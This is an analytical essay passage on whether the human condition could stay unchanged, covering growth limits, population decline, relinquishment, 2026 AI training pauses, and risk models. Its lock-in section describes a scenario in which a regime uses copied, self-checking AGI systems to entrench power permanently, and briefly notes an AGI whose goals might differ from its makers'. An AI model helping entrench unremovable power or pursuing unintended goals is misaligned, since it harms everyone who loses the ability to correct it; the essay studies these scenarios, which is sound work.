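In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even gradual change cannot continue for very long by historical standards. Under this "business as usual," the economy grows by a few percent a year and life changes at a pace people can keep up with. Growth of 2 percent a year doubles output about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, less time than has passed since farming began, output would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

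Karnofsky argues in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that 2 percent annual growth could not continue indefinitely, even if people kept inventing better uses for the same atoms. He makes extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,150 years. To sustain that growth for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better.

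He accepts that this is possible in theory, but it would require fundamentally re-engineering human experience. Growth could therefore continue for that long only by destroying the familiar way of life that made steady growth seem normal. Otherwise growth must slow down, speed up until it hits the limits sooner, or end in collapse. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years.

Karnofsky's calculation allows for a plateau, since stagnation is one of these outcomes, but growth would have to stop soon for that plateau to resemble the present. At 2 percent a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century, 50-fold in two centuries and 20,000-fold in five. If we knew only that growth must end within the next 82 centuries, and thought each century equally likely, the chance of its ending in this one would be a little over 1 percent. This estimate is crude, and real evidence of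 a slowdown would change it a great deal, but it illustrates how much of a coincidence the static view requires.

### How survival can favour unchanged worlds

There is good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that catastrophe is equally likely in changed and unchanged worlds. Bostrom writes that most of the biggest existential risks seem to be linked to future breakthroughs that could radically expand people's ability to manipulate the world or their own biology. These breakthroughs would also transform the human condition. If so, learning that humanity survived is some evidence that it never made them.

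In an invented case with 1,000 possible worlds, half develop the powerful technologies. Of these 500 worlds, 40 percent suffer an existential catastrophe and the other 300 are transformed. Of the 500 worlds that never develop the technologies, only 5 percent suffer a catastrophe, and the other 475 survive without being transformed. So 300 of the 775 surviving worlds, or 39 percent, are transformed. If catastrophe had been equally likely in both groups, the share would have been 50 percent.

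So it is a mistake to use the probability that humanity develops such technologies as the probability of transformation given survival. The size of the error depends on how much the danger differs between the two groups. If the technologies carried a 10 percent risk instead of 40 percent, about 49 percent of the survivors would be transformed.

This effect can reverse over time. Bostrom suggests that once a civilization has survived creating superintelligence, or has spread to many solar systems, its risk of extinction might drop sharply. Suppose the transformed worlds in this example face no further risk, while the untransformed ones keep losing 5 percent of their number every century. After nine more centuries, about 299 untransformed worlds are left and the transformed share is back to 50 percent. That share then keeps rising, even though no more worlds develop the technologies.

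### The long stasis of prehistory

The long wait for farming is a serious objection to this argument. Baum and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that humans have had similar cognitive capabilities for about 250,000 to 300,000 years, so a lack of intelligence does not explain the delay. If the yearly chance of such a change had been 0.1 percent, so long a wait would have been practically impossible. One agricultural revolution in 250,000 years suggests a rate nearer 0.0004 percent, and at that rate humanity would have a 96 percent chance of remaining unchanged for the next 10,000 years.

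The best reply is that u depends on circumstances, which have changed. Baum and colleagues discuss the possibility that farming needed the warm and unusually stable climate of the last 10,000 years. Of the three warm periods between ice ages in the past 300,000 years, only the present one produced agriculture, though they caution that three cases are too few for a reliable conclusion. A few million scattered foragers also had far fewer chances to invent things and pass them on than eight billion people with cities, specialised workers and written records. Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the period after 1500. As he admits, such books probably favour the recent past, but hardly by enough to explain a gap that size.

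A rate taken from the last 10,000 years would be more relevant. Two revolutions in that time, the agricultural and the industrial, give a rate of about 0.02 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding another change of the same size is 82 percent over 1,000 years and 14 percent over 10,000. Two events are very little evidence, and the true rate is probably higher now, because for most of that period societies invented things much more slowly than they do today. But the estimate suggests that, without evidence about particular technologies, the argument from time supports expecting change over millennia and gives little reason to expect it this century.

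In prehistory, people with modern brains also remained in nearly the same material condition for a quarter of a million years. If some future event restored the circumstances that kept invention slow, another very long stasis would be possible.

### How wide the band is

The argument also depends on where one draws the edges of the band. Baum and colleagues call the boundaries of the status quo fuzzy and debatable. Continuity could mean that the state of civilization stays the same, that its trends stay the same, or that the trends keep changing as they have been. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for five centuries has kept its trend, but its state has changed beyond recognition. Baum and colleagues count a future as status quo if its important attributes would be broadly recognisable to people today, which is sensible but still open to much argument.

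Bostrom's diagrams can make the matter look more settled than it is. He stretches the vertical axis until the human band looks like a thin strip, and says that staying in it forever looks increasingly peculiar as the scale changes. But the strip looks thin only because he has drawn so much space above it. We have reason to believe in that space because of the evidence about feasible technologies, not because of the graph, which he says is only schematic.

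In the formula, a wider band means a smaller u and a longer wait. The value of u is larger if leaving the band means transformative change than if it means passing one of the posthuman thresholds, which are much further away. In either case, the chance of staying in the band shrinks towards zero over time, as long as levels above it are reachable and u does not fall too fast. But the choice of width can move the expected date of leaving by thousands of years, so a claim that the human condition "will change" means little until someone specifies how much change counts.

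Passing any one of the posthuman thresholds is enough to leave the band, so their separate chances add up. If five independent kinds of change each had a yearly chance of 0.02 percent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 0.1 percent a year. Having several thresholds makes humanity more likely to leave the band eventually, but it also makes that conclusion less informative, because only one thing need have changed.

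## What could stop the human condition from changing

The argument from time fails if something drives the yearly chance of leaving the human band towards zero and keeps it there. Nature might set a limit, new ideas might run short, people might agree to give up technology, or a regime might entrench itself and prevent any change of course. To support the view that life will go on much as it does now, any of these would have to last for thousands of years. It would also have to hold life near its present state, but it might as easily stop development at a much richer or stranger level.

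### Physical limits and complexity barriers

The laws of physics limit what any technology can do, but a civilization reaches those limits only at technological maturity. The laws would keep humanity inside the band only if they ruled out every posthuman condition, and Bostrom argues that they appear to permit some. He also sees no fundamental obstacle to building the technologies required.

A posthuman condition might be possible but too hard to reach. Bostrom points out, though, that only a difficulty people cannot break down into feasible steps would produce a permanent plateau. If reaching a posthuman condition takes a great many feasible steps, their number affects only how long it takes. For a plateau, every route would have to depend on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and that engineers could neither improve by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested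 parts.

Some writers have argued that barriers of roughly this kind exist. In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make a complex system safer often backfire, because the safety mechanisms add complexity and create new ways for the parts to interact badly. For example, hiring more guards for a site raises the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them. Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has already run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom calls these arguments problematic without going into much detail. His main reply, which does not depend on refuting them, is that the barriers would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

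The strength of this reply depends on whether the routes fail independently. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 50 percent chance of meeting an insurmountable barrier. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 percent. But if one fact decides all three, such as a limit on how large a system people can manage, the chance is still 50 percent. Perrow's argument is about complex systems in general, so a shared barrier is a fair worry. But living bodies are among the most complex systems known, and biologists already alter them by trial and error, so the biological route, at least, does not look like one that would halt permanently.

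The barrier might instead be a limit on how complex a society can become. Joseph Tainter argued that past societies collapsed because of diminishing returns, as they solved problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and military operations until the additions used more resources than they brought in. To explain a plateau, the same process would have to stop societies from advancing without making them collapse. Bostrom objects that posthuman technologies may not require a society much more complex than today's. This objection is modest, since nobody knows what those technologies would require, but it leaves people who believe in a barrier to show that one exists.

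Even a barrier that could never be overcome would prevent change only if it lay close to what is possible today. One that stopped life expectancy just short of 500 years would still let people live to 200. For life to stay as it is, engineers would already have to be close to their final limits in medicine, energy, computing and everything else.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that Bostrom's expectation of posthumanity depends on current trends in technology continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence being feasible, and that nobody can guarantee either. The feasibility of superintelligence matters less than this suggests, because Bostrom allows for several routes to posthumanity. The continuation of the trends matters more, and neither physics nor complexity settles whether they will continue.

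### Fewer new ideas and fewer people

In many economic models, long-run growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that, across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

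Growth continued anyway because, as Bloom and colleagues explain, large increases in research effort offset falling research productivity. Ideas getting harder to find therefore does not by itself imply stagnation, but it does if research effort stops growing.

One of the co-authors, the economist Charles Jones, has worked out what would happen if the number of people fell. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, describes the production of ideas with the equation

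growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas, N is the population, and α is a constant. Everyone in the model both works and occasionally has ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra people speed up the growth of the stock. If λ is 1, twice as many people add to it twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. In the simplest version, income per person rises in proportion to A.

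From the case studies by Bloom and colleagues, Jones takes a β of about 3 when λ is 1. With those values, N must grow by 3 percent a year to keep A growing by 1 percent. If N instead shrinks at a constant rate η, the growth of ideas fades away and income per person approaches a ceiling:

long-run income ÷ today's income = (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of productivity. If g and η are both 1 percent, the right-hand side is the cube root of 4, so income levels off about 59 percent above today's. An alternative pair of estimates, λ = ¾ and β = 2, gives a ceiling about 90 percent above today's income. Even if ideas were not getting harder to find, income would level off at about 2.7 times its present value. Jones calls this the *Empty Planet* result because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

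The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the population shrinks. The table applies his equation with λ = 1, β = 3 and initial productivity growth of 1 percent a year. Income is shown as a multiple of today's, and the population starts at 8.3 billion.

| Yearly change in population | Income after 100 years | Income after 1,000 years | Long-run income | Population after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
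| −1% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 380,000 |
| −0.5% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | about 56 million |
| −0.1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | about 3 billion |
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | no ceiling | 8.3 billion |

On these estimates, growth slows mostly because ideas become harder to find, so the four cases hardly differ after a century. With a constant population, income has no upper limit, but after 10,000 years it would still be less than seven times today's.

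Brink Lindsey, a writer at the Niskanen Center think tank, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model in *Is dynamism doomed?* (2023). Lindsey considers six causes of slowing progress and finds that only diminishing returns combined with a population that has stopped growing look like a hard limit. A society with a constant population can add researchers only by moving people out of other work, so the number of researchers can't grow forever. If one worker in a hundred did research today and the number had to rise by 3 percent a year, the whole workforce would be doing research in a little over 150 years. After that, Lindsey expects progress to slow until it stops. In Jones's model progress never completely stops, though people living through the slowdown might not notice the difference.

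The world's population may eventually shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses put fertility at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, slightly below its earlier projection of 10.4 billion. What happens after the peak is uncertain, but Jones sees nothing about family life that would make couples settle on two children rather than fewer. He stresses that his results are not a forecast.

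Jones points out that the survivors would not grow rich by inheriting everyone else's buildings and machines, because capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent. If knowledge decayed as well, living standards would fall. He mentions Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years.

The decline could also become hard to reverse. Jones finds that if society adopts better policies early, for example by subsidising childbearing, population and income can both keep growing forever. But the longer it waits, the fewer people share a large stock of ideas, and the less each additional person adds to it. In his calibration, once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even a planner who wanted the best for each generation would eventually let the population dwindle.

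A shrinking population could therefore hold income down for a very long time, but not permanently. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, 8.3 billion people become fewer than a million in about 900 years, and nobody is left after about 2,300. A decline that never ends is a slow extinction, which Bostrom classifies separately from the plateau. If fertility recovers before then, new ideas start to arrive faster again. Only a population that stayed at a steady level would give something like a plateau, and even then technology would improve slowly.

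Jones lists several ways out. AI might produce ideas without more people. Medicine might reduce mortality enough for the population to grow despite low fertility. Or groups with many children might come to make up most of humanity. He cites research on Israel's ultraorthodox community, where fertility was above seven children per woman. If such a group made up a thousandth of the world's population and grew by 2 percent a year while everyone else shrank by 1 percent, it would be the majority after about 230 years, provided that its children stayed in it and kept having large families. That is a big assumption, but there are many such groups, and only one has to keep growing this way.

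Of the candidates, a shortage of ideas and people comes closest to leaving material life as it is. It could happen without tyranny or agreement, and average income might not even double. But population is one of the basic parameters of the human condition, and a world of 56 million people would be very different from this one. Other things can also change while income stays flat. Lindsey distinguishes economic stagnation from an end to technological progress. He considers the first a present danger in rich democracies but does not expect the second soon. Italy's income per person was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2000, but invention did not stop. Lindsey imagines cheap anti-ageing therapies that lengthen life by more than the whole twentieth century did, yet shrink the economy because people no longer spend enormous sums on the diseases of old age. Even if inventions came slowly, there would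 be many chances for one like that over thousands of years.

### Giving technology up

People might also deliberately decide not to develop a technology, which is called relinquishment. Relinquishment could in principle stop development at any level, including today's, so it avoids the coincidence that a natural barrier would require. Bostrom also allows that institutions or attitudes might block further development without anyone intending it. He thinks either explanation has to overcome four difficulties.

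Stopping change would take a motive strong enough to overcome what looks like an inexorable process of research and innovation. Lindsey's cultural causes offer one. He argues that wealth makes people cautious because they have more to lose, that a strong aversion to technologies that intervene in the physical world on a large scale has developed since the 1960s, and that affluent societies have turned their attention from physical problems to social relations and psychic health. He calls these reactions "thermostatic". If he is right, they could be the mechanism missing from the argument from time, pushing civilization back whenever it strays too far. Prosperity would increase resistance to further change, and hardship would presumably weaken it.

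Lindsey doubts that such resistance could end invention, but he thinks it could stop inventions from spreading. He draws a comparison with the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device more than 2,000 years old that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon. Apparently nobody thought of using its remarkably skilled makers' techniques for something as practical as a clock. Still, he notes that rich societies have lived with these attitudes for decades and are "still muddling along". The attitudes also seem more likely to block power stations than medicines, since a voter who objects to a dam in her valley may accept a pill that keeps her healthy at ninety.

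The next difficulty Bostrom raises is enforcement, because relinquishment works only if no country or underground movement can continue the research. The unilateralist's curse makes this hard when many groups could go ahead, and harder still if general progress makes the forbidden work cheaper. To keep the cost from falling, a ban might also have to cover much of the related research.

The policy then has to last for tens of thousands of years or longer. For a ban to have an even chance of surviving 10,000 years, its chance of repeal in any one year can be no more than about 0.007 percent, or one in 14,000. Very few human institutions have lasted long enough to show whether that is achievable, and a ban on something people want would face steady pressure for repeal.

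The last difficulty is that the solutions to the others might themselves make the condition posthuman. If mind-control technology or total surveillance kept everyone in the world permanently obedient, those measures, or their effects on culture and politics, might be enough of a change to count. Bostrom raises this as a question, and I would not assume the answer is yes. A world of eight billion closely watched people who live to 73 passes none of his specific thresholds, so it would have to qualify under the vague final clause about changes of similar size. The difficulty is therefore inconclusive as an objection to plateaus in general. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that life would go on as it does now, because people who could not do research, talk or travel without supervision would have lost a good deal of ordinary life to preserve the rest.

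The attempts to slow AI in 2026 fell far short of relinquishment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The same month, Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

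All of these are proposals to continue later or more slowly. OpenAI's pauses covered one company's work, and its September announcement named the condition for ending the pause. Amodei's title refers to pacing the frontier, which assumes that the frontier keeps moving. These episodes show that even the people building a technology can have a motive for restraint, which is relevant to the first of Bostrom's difficulties, but they offer little evidence about whether restraint could be permanent.

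By the formula for the argument from time, a temporary pause makes almost no difference to whether the human condition eventually changes. If the yearly chance of leaving the band is 0.1 percent, and a worldwide pause reduces it to zero for ten years, the chance of still being in the band after 1,000 years rises from 36.8 percent to 37.1 percent. Such a delay may still be extremely valuable for safety. But a pause would make a large difference to the long-run outcome only if people with both the power and the desire to renew it kept doing so.

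### A regime that nobody can dislodge

No past regime has been permanent, partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or inventions disrupt their plans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technology could remove these causes of change. He compares history so far to the wild movement of a roulette ball before it settles into one slot.

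He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans across a wide range of intellectual work.) The paper counts a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes were realistically possible afterwards. A locked-in world can therefore keep changing in many ways, and its rulers may remain free to alter the locked-in feature, as long as they almost certainly won't.

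In MacAskill's summary of their mechanism, a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then either gives that AGI control over the government or builds every military and police system to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because the working copies learn and might drift from their original goals, it regularly reloads an original to check them. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the American constitution.

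Copying makes loss very unlikely. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of destruction every year, and the regime replaces any losses at the end of the year, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, or about 0.01 percent over a million years. But a war or a saboteur could destroy several copies at once, which would make the real risk much higher. Copying also preserves mistakes. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution from the beginning, checking it against the original would confirm the misunderstanding.

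Other technologies could have a similar effect. Rulers who did not age, or who uploaded their minds to computers, would not need successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design the next generation's preferences would not need to watch for rebels, because nobody would want to rebel. People might also make themselves unable to change their beliefs in response to evidence, perhaps to prove loyalty to a religion or party.

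None of this has to be in place at the start. Leaders who expect to hold power for 10 years might use that time to make another 20 likely, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. How long the regime lasts depends on whether its risk of failure falls. If each extension has a 90 percent chance of success, the regime has a 35 percent chance of completing ten of them, which would take 10,230 years. But because the risk stays at 10 percent, the regime is certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves with every extension, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

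The argument needs a reason why the risk would keep falling, and MacAskill offers several. Advanced AI would forecast better, so leaders would make fewer mistakes. Floods and diseases would become manageable. At technological maturity, no new inventions would remain to disrupt plans. A single world power would have no rivals. Several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence had become far easier than attack, as he thinks it might be between star systems. They could also bind one another with treaties enforced by AI systems on both sides, though each would need to be able to inspect the other's systems and understand what they were built to do.

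These reasons are weakest in the early stages, when the regime still has rivals and new technologies keep appearing. Its AGI might not have the goals its makers intended. A dictator might also have second thoughts. MacAskill accepts that one could choose to give up power or reflect at length on values, though he thinks this unlikely. The regime would also have little direct evidence that its arrangements could last a million years, since it could test them only by waiting. Still, this is the only proposed mechanism that explains why the yearly chance of change might keep shrinking, as it must for a plateau to be permanent.

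MacAskill considers lock-in reasonably likely, though he is not confident it will happen. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future could be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. This does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the human condition stops changing, because those events could lead to a future utterly unlike the present.

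Most of what he describes would lock in values or power while everything else changed. One of his examples is the liberal values of the American founders, which have persisted in recognisable form for about 250 years. Over the same period, average global life expectancy more than doubled and most Americans stopped farming. Bostrom similarly argues that even if Francis Fukuyama were right that liberal democracy is the final form of government, the people living under it could still become posthuman.

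Lock-in would keep life as it is now only if the rulers wanted that and used their power to stop people from living longer, growing much richer or altering themselves. Such a regime, backed by close surveillance, is probably the most durable way to keep humanity inside the band, assuming that staying there would be safe. But on MacAskill's account, the rulers could make it last only with AGI, and probably only after rapid technological development had already transformed the economy and the state. They would then have to undo or conceal much of that transformation so that people could live roughly as they do in the twenty-first century, while machines supervised them to prevent any other way of life.

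## Whether staying as we are would be safe

If the present human condition is itself dangerous, a society that keeps it unchanged will eventually fail to survive, so people who want lasting safety will have to change it.

### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* is danger that builds up for as long as humanity remains in a given condition. For example, while several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, each year adds another chance that a false alarm will start a war. *Transition risk* is danger that humanity faces once, when it passes from one condition to another. Building the first machine far more capable than its makers might be an example, and the risk would depend more on how well people prepared than on how long it took. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which used the term "step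 risk" for what Toby Ord later called transition risk.

Staying the same is not dangerous in itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000. Foragers who faced only that danger had at least an even chance of lasting another 600,000 years. People today also face dangers from the technology they have developed. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, or about 9.5 percent a century. That is hundreds of times the natural rate, but the review assumed it in order to set a discount rate, and nobody has measured the true figure.

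### A rocket in mid-air

Bostrom uses a rocket to explain why humanity shouldn't simply try to make its present condition last. A rocket is in a sustainable state on the launch pad, where it could stand for a long time, and also when it is coasting through space. In mid-air, however, it is burning fuel that will soon run out. The pilot could throttle back until the rocket barely hovered, to stay up longer, but it would crash once the tank was empty. To reach space, the pilot has to burn fuel faster. Bostrom therefore recommends aiming for a sustainable *trajectory*, a path of development with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, rather than a sustainable state. He adds that humanity's problem, unlike the rocket's, has no known solution.

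In this analogy, the hovering rocket stands for life as it is now. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hovering rocket is certain to crash at a predictable time, while a humanity that stayed as it is would run a risk each year. How bad that is depends on the size of the risk.

The analogy also leaves out landing, which would mean giving up technology we already have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but people would go on to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. This assumes that they would develop the same technologies again. The argument would not apply to people who gave up those technologies for good, if they could.

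### When a dangerous change pays off

Suppose, for illustration, that staying in the present condition carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, while moving to some other condition carries a one-time risk of 20 percent, then 0.001 percent a year. Catastrophe here means only extinction or unrecovered collapse, because Bostrom's definition would also count a permanent halt, even if everyone lived.

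By the formula for constant yearly hazards, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−0.001T) for a humanity that stays, and 0.8 × exp(−0.00001T) for one that makes the transition now. After a century, staying looks better, at 90 percent against 80. After 1,000 years it is 37 percent against 79, and after 10,000 years, 0.005 percent against 72. The lines cross at

T = −ln(1 − q) ÷ (s − s′)

where q is the one-off risk, s is the yearly risk of staying, and s′ is the yearly risk afterwards. With the numbers above, that is about 225 years. The table changes one number at a time.

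| Case | Yearly risk of staying | One-off risk | Yearly risk afterwards | Transition is safer beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 20% | 0.001% | 225 years |
| Safer transition | 0.1% | 5% | 0.001% | 52 years |
| Riskier transition | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% | 700 years |
| Nearly hopeless transition | 0.1% | 90% | 0.001% | 2,300 years |
| Staying is more dangerous | 1% | 20% | 0.001% | 22 years |
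| Staying is less dangerous | 0.01% | 20% | 0.001% | 2,500 years |
| New condition is only half as dangerous | 0.1% | 20% | 0.05% | 450 years |
| New condition is no safer | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | never |

If the yearly risk afterwards is lower, even a 90 percent chance of disaster is worth accepting over a long enough period. This result reflects the length of the period more than the wisdom of the gamble. People who care mainly about the next few generations should prefer to stay in most of these cases. If people could make the present condition about as safe as the new one, for instance through disarmament, they would have no safety reason to leave it.

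Humanity could also delay the transition. If safety research halves the transition risk every 25 years, waiting 50 years carries a risk of about 5 percent during the wait and 5 percent in the transition. That leaves a 90 percent chance of surviving both, compared with 80 percent for going at once. From about the hundredth year on, the delayed transition also gives better odds of survival than never making it. In Binder's model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of surviving the transition by a larger proportion than that year's state risk. In this example the best delay is about 63 years, and a delay of 225 years brings the odds back to 80 percent. If the research doesn't reduce the transition risk at all, waiting 50 years lowers the odds to 76 percent.

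### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm, and cannot feasibly be defended against. He suggests that the atomic bomb might have been one if it did not require fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. If anyone could have built the bomb from common materials, civilization could not have lasted, because in a large enough population somebody will use whatever destructive power is available.

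In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom turned this into a general claim. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns or solve coordination problems with one another, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

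His main remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing a catastrophe. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with computers screening the recordings and alerting human officers. Global governance means an authority, or a binding arrangement among states, strong enough to stop governments from racing or attacking one another.

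Either remedy would alter the social order, which is one of the basic parameters of human life, even if incomes and lifespans stayed the same. Narrower measures are sometimes enough. Because fissile material is hard to make, governments can guard against homemade nuclear weapons without monitoring every home, but other dangerous inventions may not require anything so hard to make.

Bostrom also accepts that monitoring the whole world could create existential risks of its own, such as permanent rule by a repressive regime. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.05 percent but added a 0.05 percent yearly risk of such rule, humanity would be no safer from existential catastrophe overall.

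The urn illustrates transition risk, so on its own it favours stopping, since a society that draws no more balls never draws a black one. But stopping would not remove the dangers from balls already drawn.

### Growing rich enough to be careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually lowers the total danger. Their first argument assumes that the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Unless development stops, humanity passes through every level once, and the danger it faces at each level depends on how long it stays there. Moving faster therefore lowers the total danger if the yearly danger at advanced levels falls towards zero quickly enough. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it falls, but too slowly for humanity to survive at the present pace, speeding up temporarily makes no difference, though a permanently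 faster pace can make survival possible. A permanent halt makes catastrophe certain, because humanity then faces the same yearly danger forever.

Nothing in this argument shows that advanced technology will be safe, so they add a planner who can buy safety:

C = A × x

yearly hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and C is what they do consume. The planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety by banning risky production methods or funding services such as pandemic detection. δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

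Whether humanity can survive indefinitely in this model depends on two conditions. First, β must exceed α. If it does, the hazard would fall in a society that held its consumption fixed and put every further gain into safety. If it does not, people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption towards zero.

The second condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is above 1, the satisfaction consumption can give has a ceiling. As people get richer, they gain less and less from another one percent of income but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they keep giving up more for safety. The hazard eventually falls exponentially, and the total danger stays finite. If γ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no ceiling, and the hazard falls too slowly to keep the total danger finite, or doesn't fall at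 all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with much of the evidence from macroeconomics.

The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Early on, people are poor enough that the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology before later falling. In a simulation that starts in 1949, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are not forecasts, because some of the settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

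The safe future in this model is very different from the present. In the long run, with the model's settings, technology grows by 2 percent a year, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent. The share of possible consumption that people enjoy shrinks towards zero because nearly everything goes to safety. If technology grew more slowly, as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be greater than five for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

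The answer changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard also depend on the speed of development, raised to a power ζ. Stopping development completely is then safest. If development continues and policy does not respond, speeding it up raises the total danger when ζ is above 1, lowers it when ζ is below 1, and makes no difference when ζ is exactly 1. With a careful planner, speeding up lowers the danger over a wider range of ζ, partly because, in the model, one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this fits monitoring wastewater for diseases better than it fits equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

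A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens when AI-driven growth raises the hazard and nobody acts to reduce it. A planner with a γ above 1 then tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth. The same preference that leads people to spend money on safety also leads them to refuse dangerous growth when spending cannot make it safer.

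### Whether the danger ever falls

All these arguments for change depend on the danger eventually falling. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that technological civilizations must pass through. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high for a few centuries and then becomes low for the civilizations that survive.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis has too little support for the weight people put on it. He starts from a model in which every century has the same value and carries the same risk r. The expected future is then worth (1 − r) ÷ r centuries, which is only four if r is 20 percent. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, his formula for the time of perils gives about 640 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, it gives about 15.

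If Thorstad is right, a transition may only replace one dangerous condition with another. That would remove the safety argument for change, but it wouldn't make the present any safer, because humanity is also doomed if it stays as it is and faces the same risk.

Thorstad also criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier draft of the economic argument for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction worry about technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology itself raises the hazard, survives that criticism. In 2020, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminished rapidly.

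The assumption of a single sensible planner is harder to defend. In a forum discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman pointed out that governments may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. Unless something restrains rivalry between states, greater wealth may therefore pay for more weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could overturn their result.

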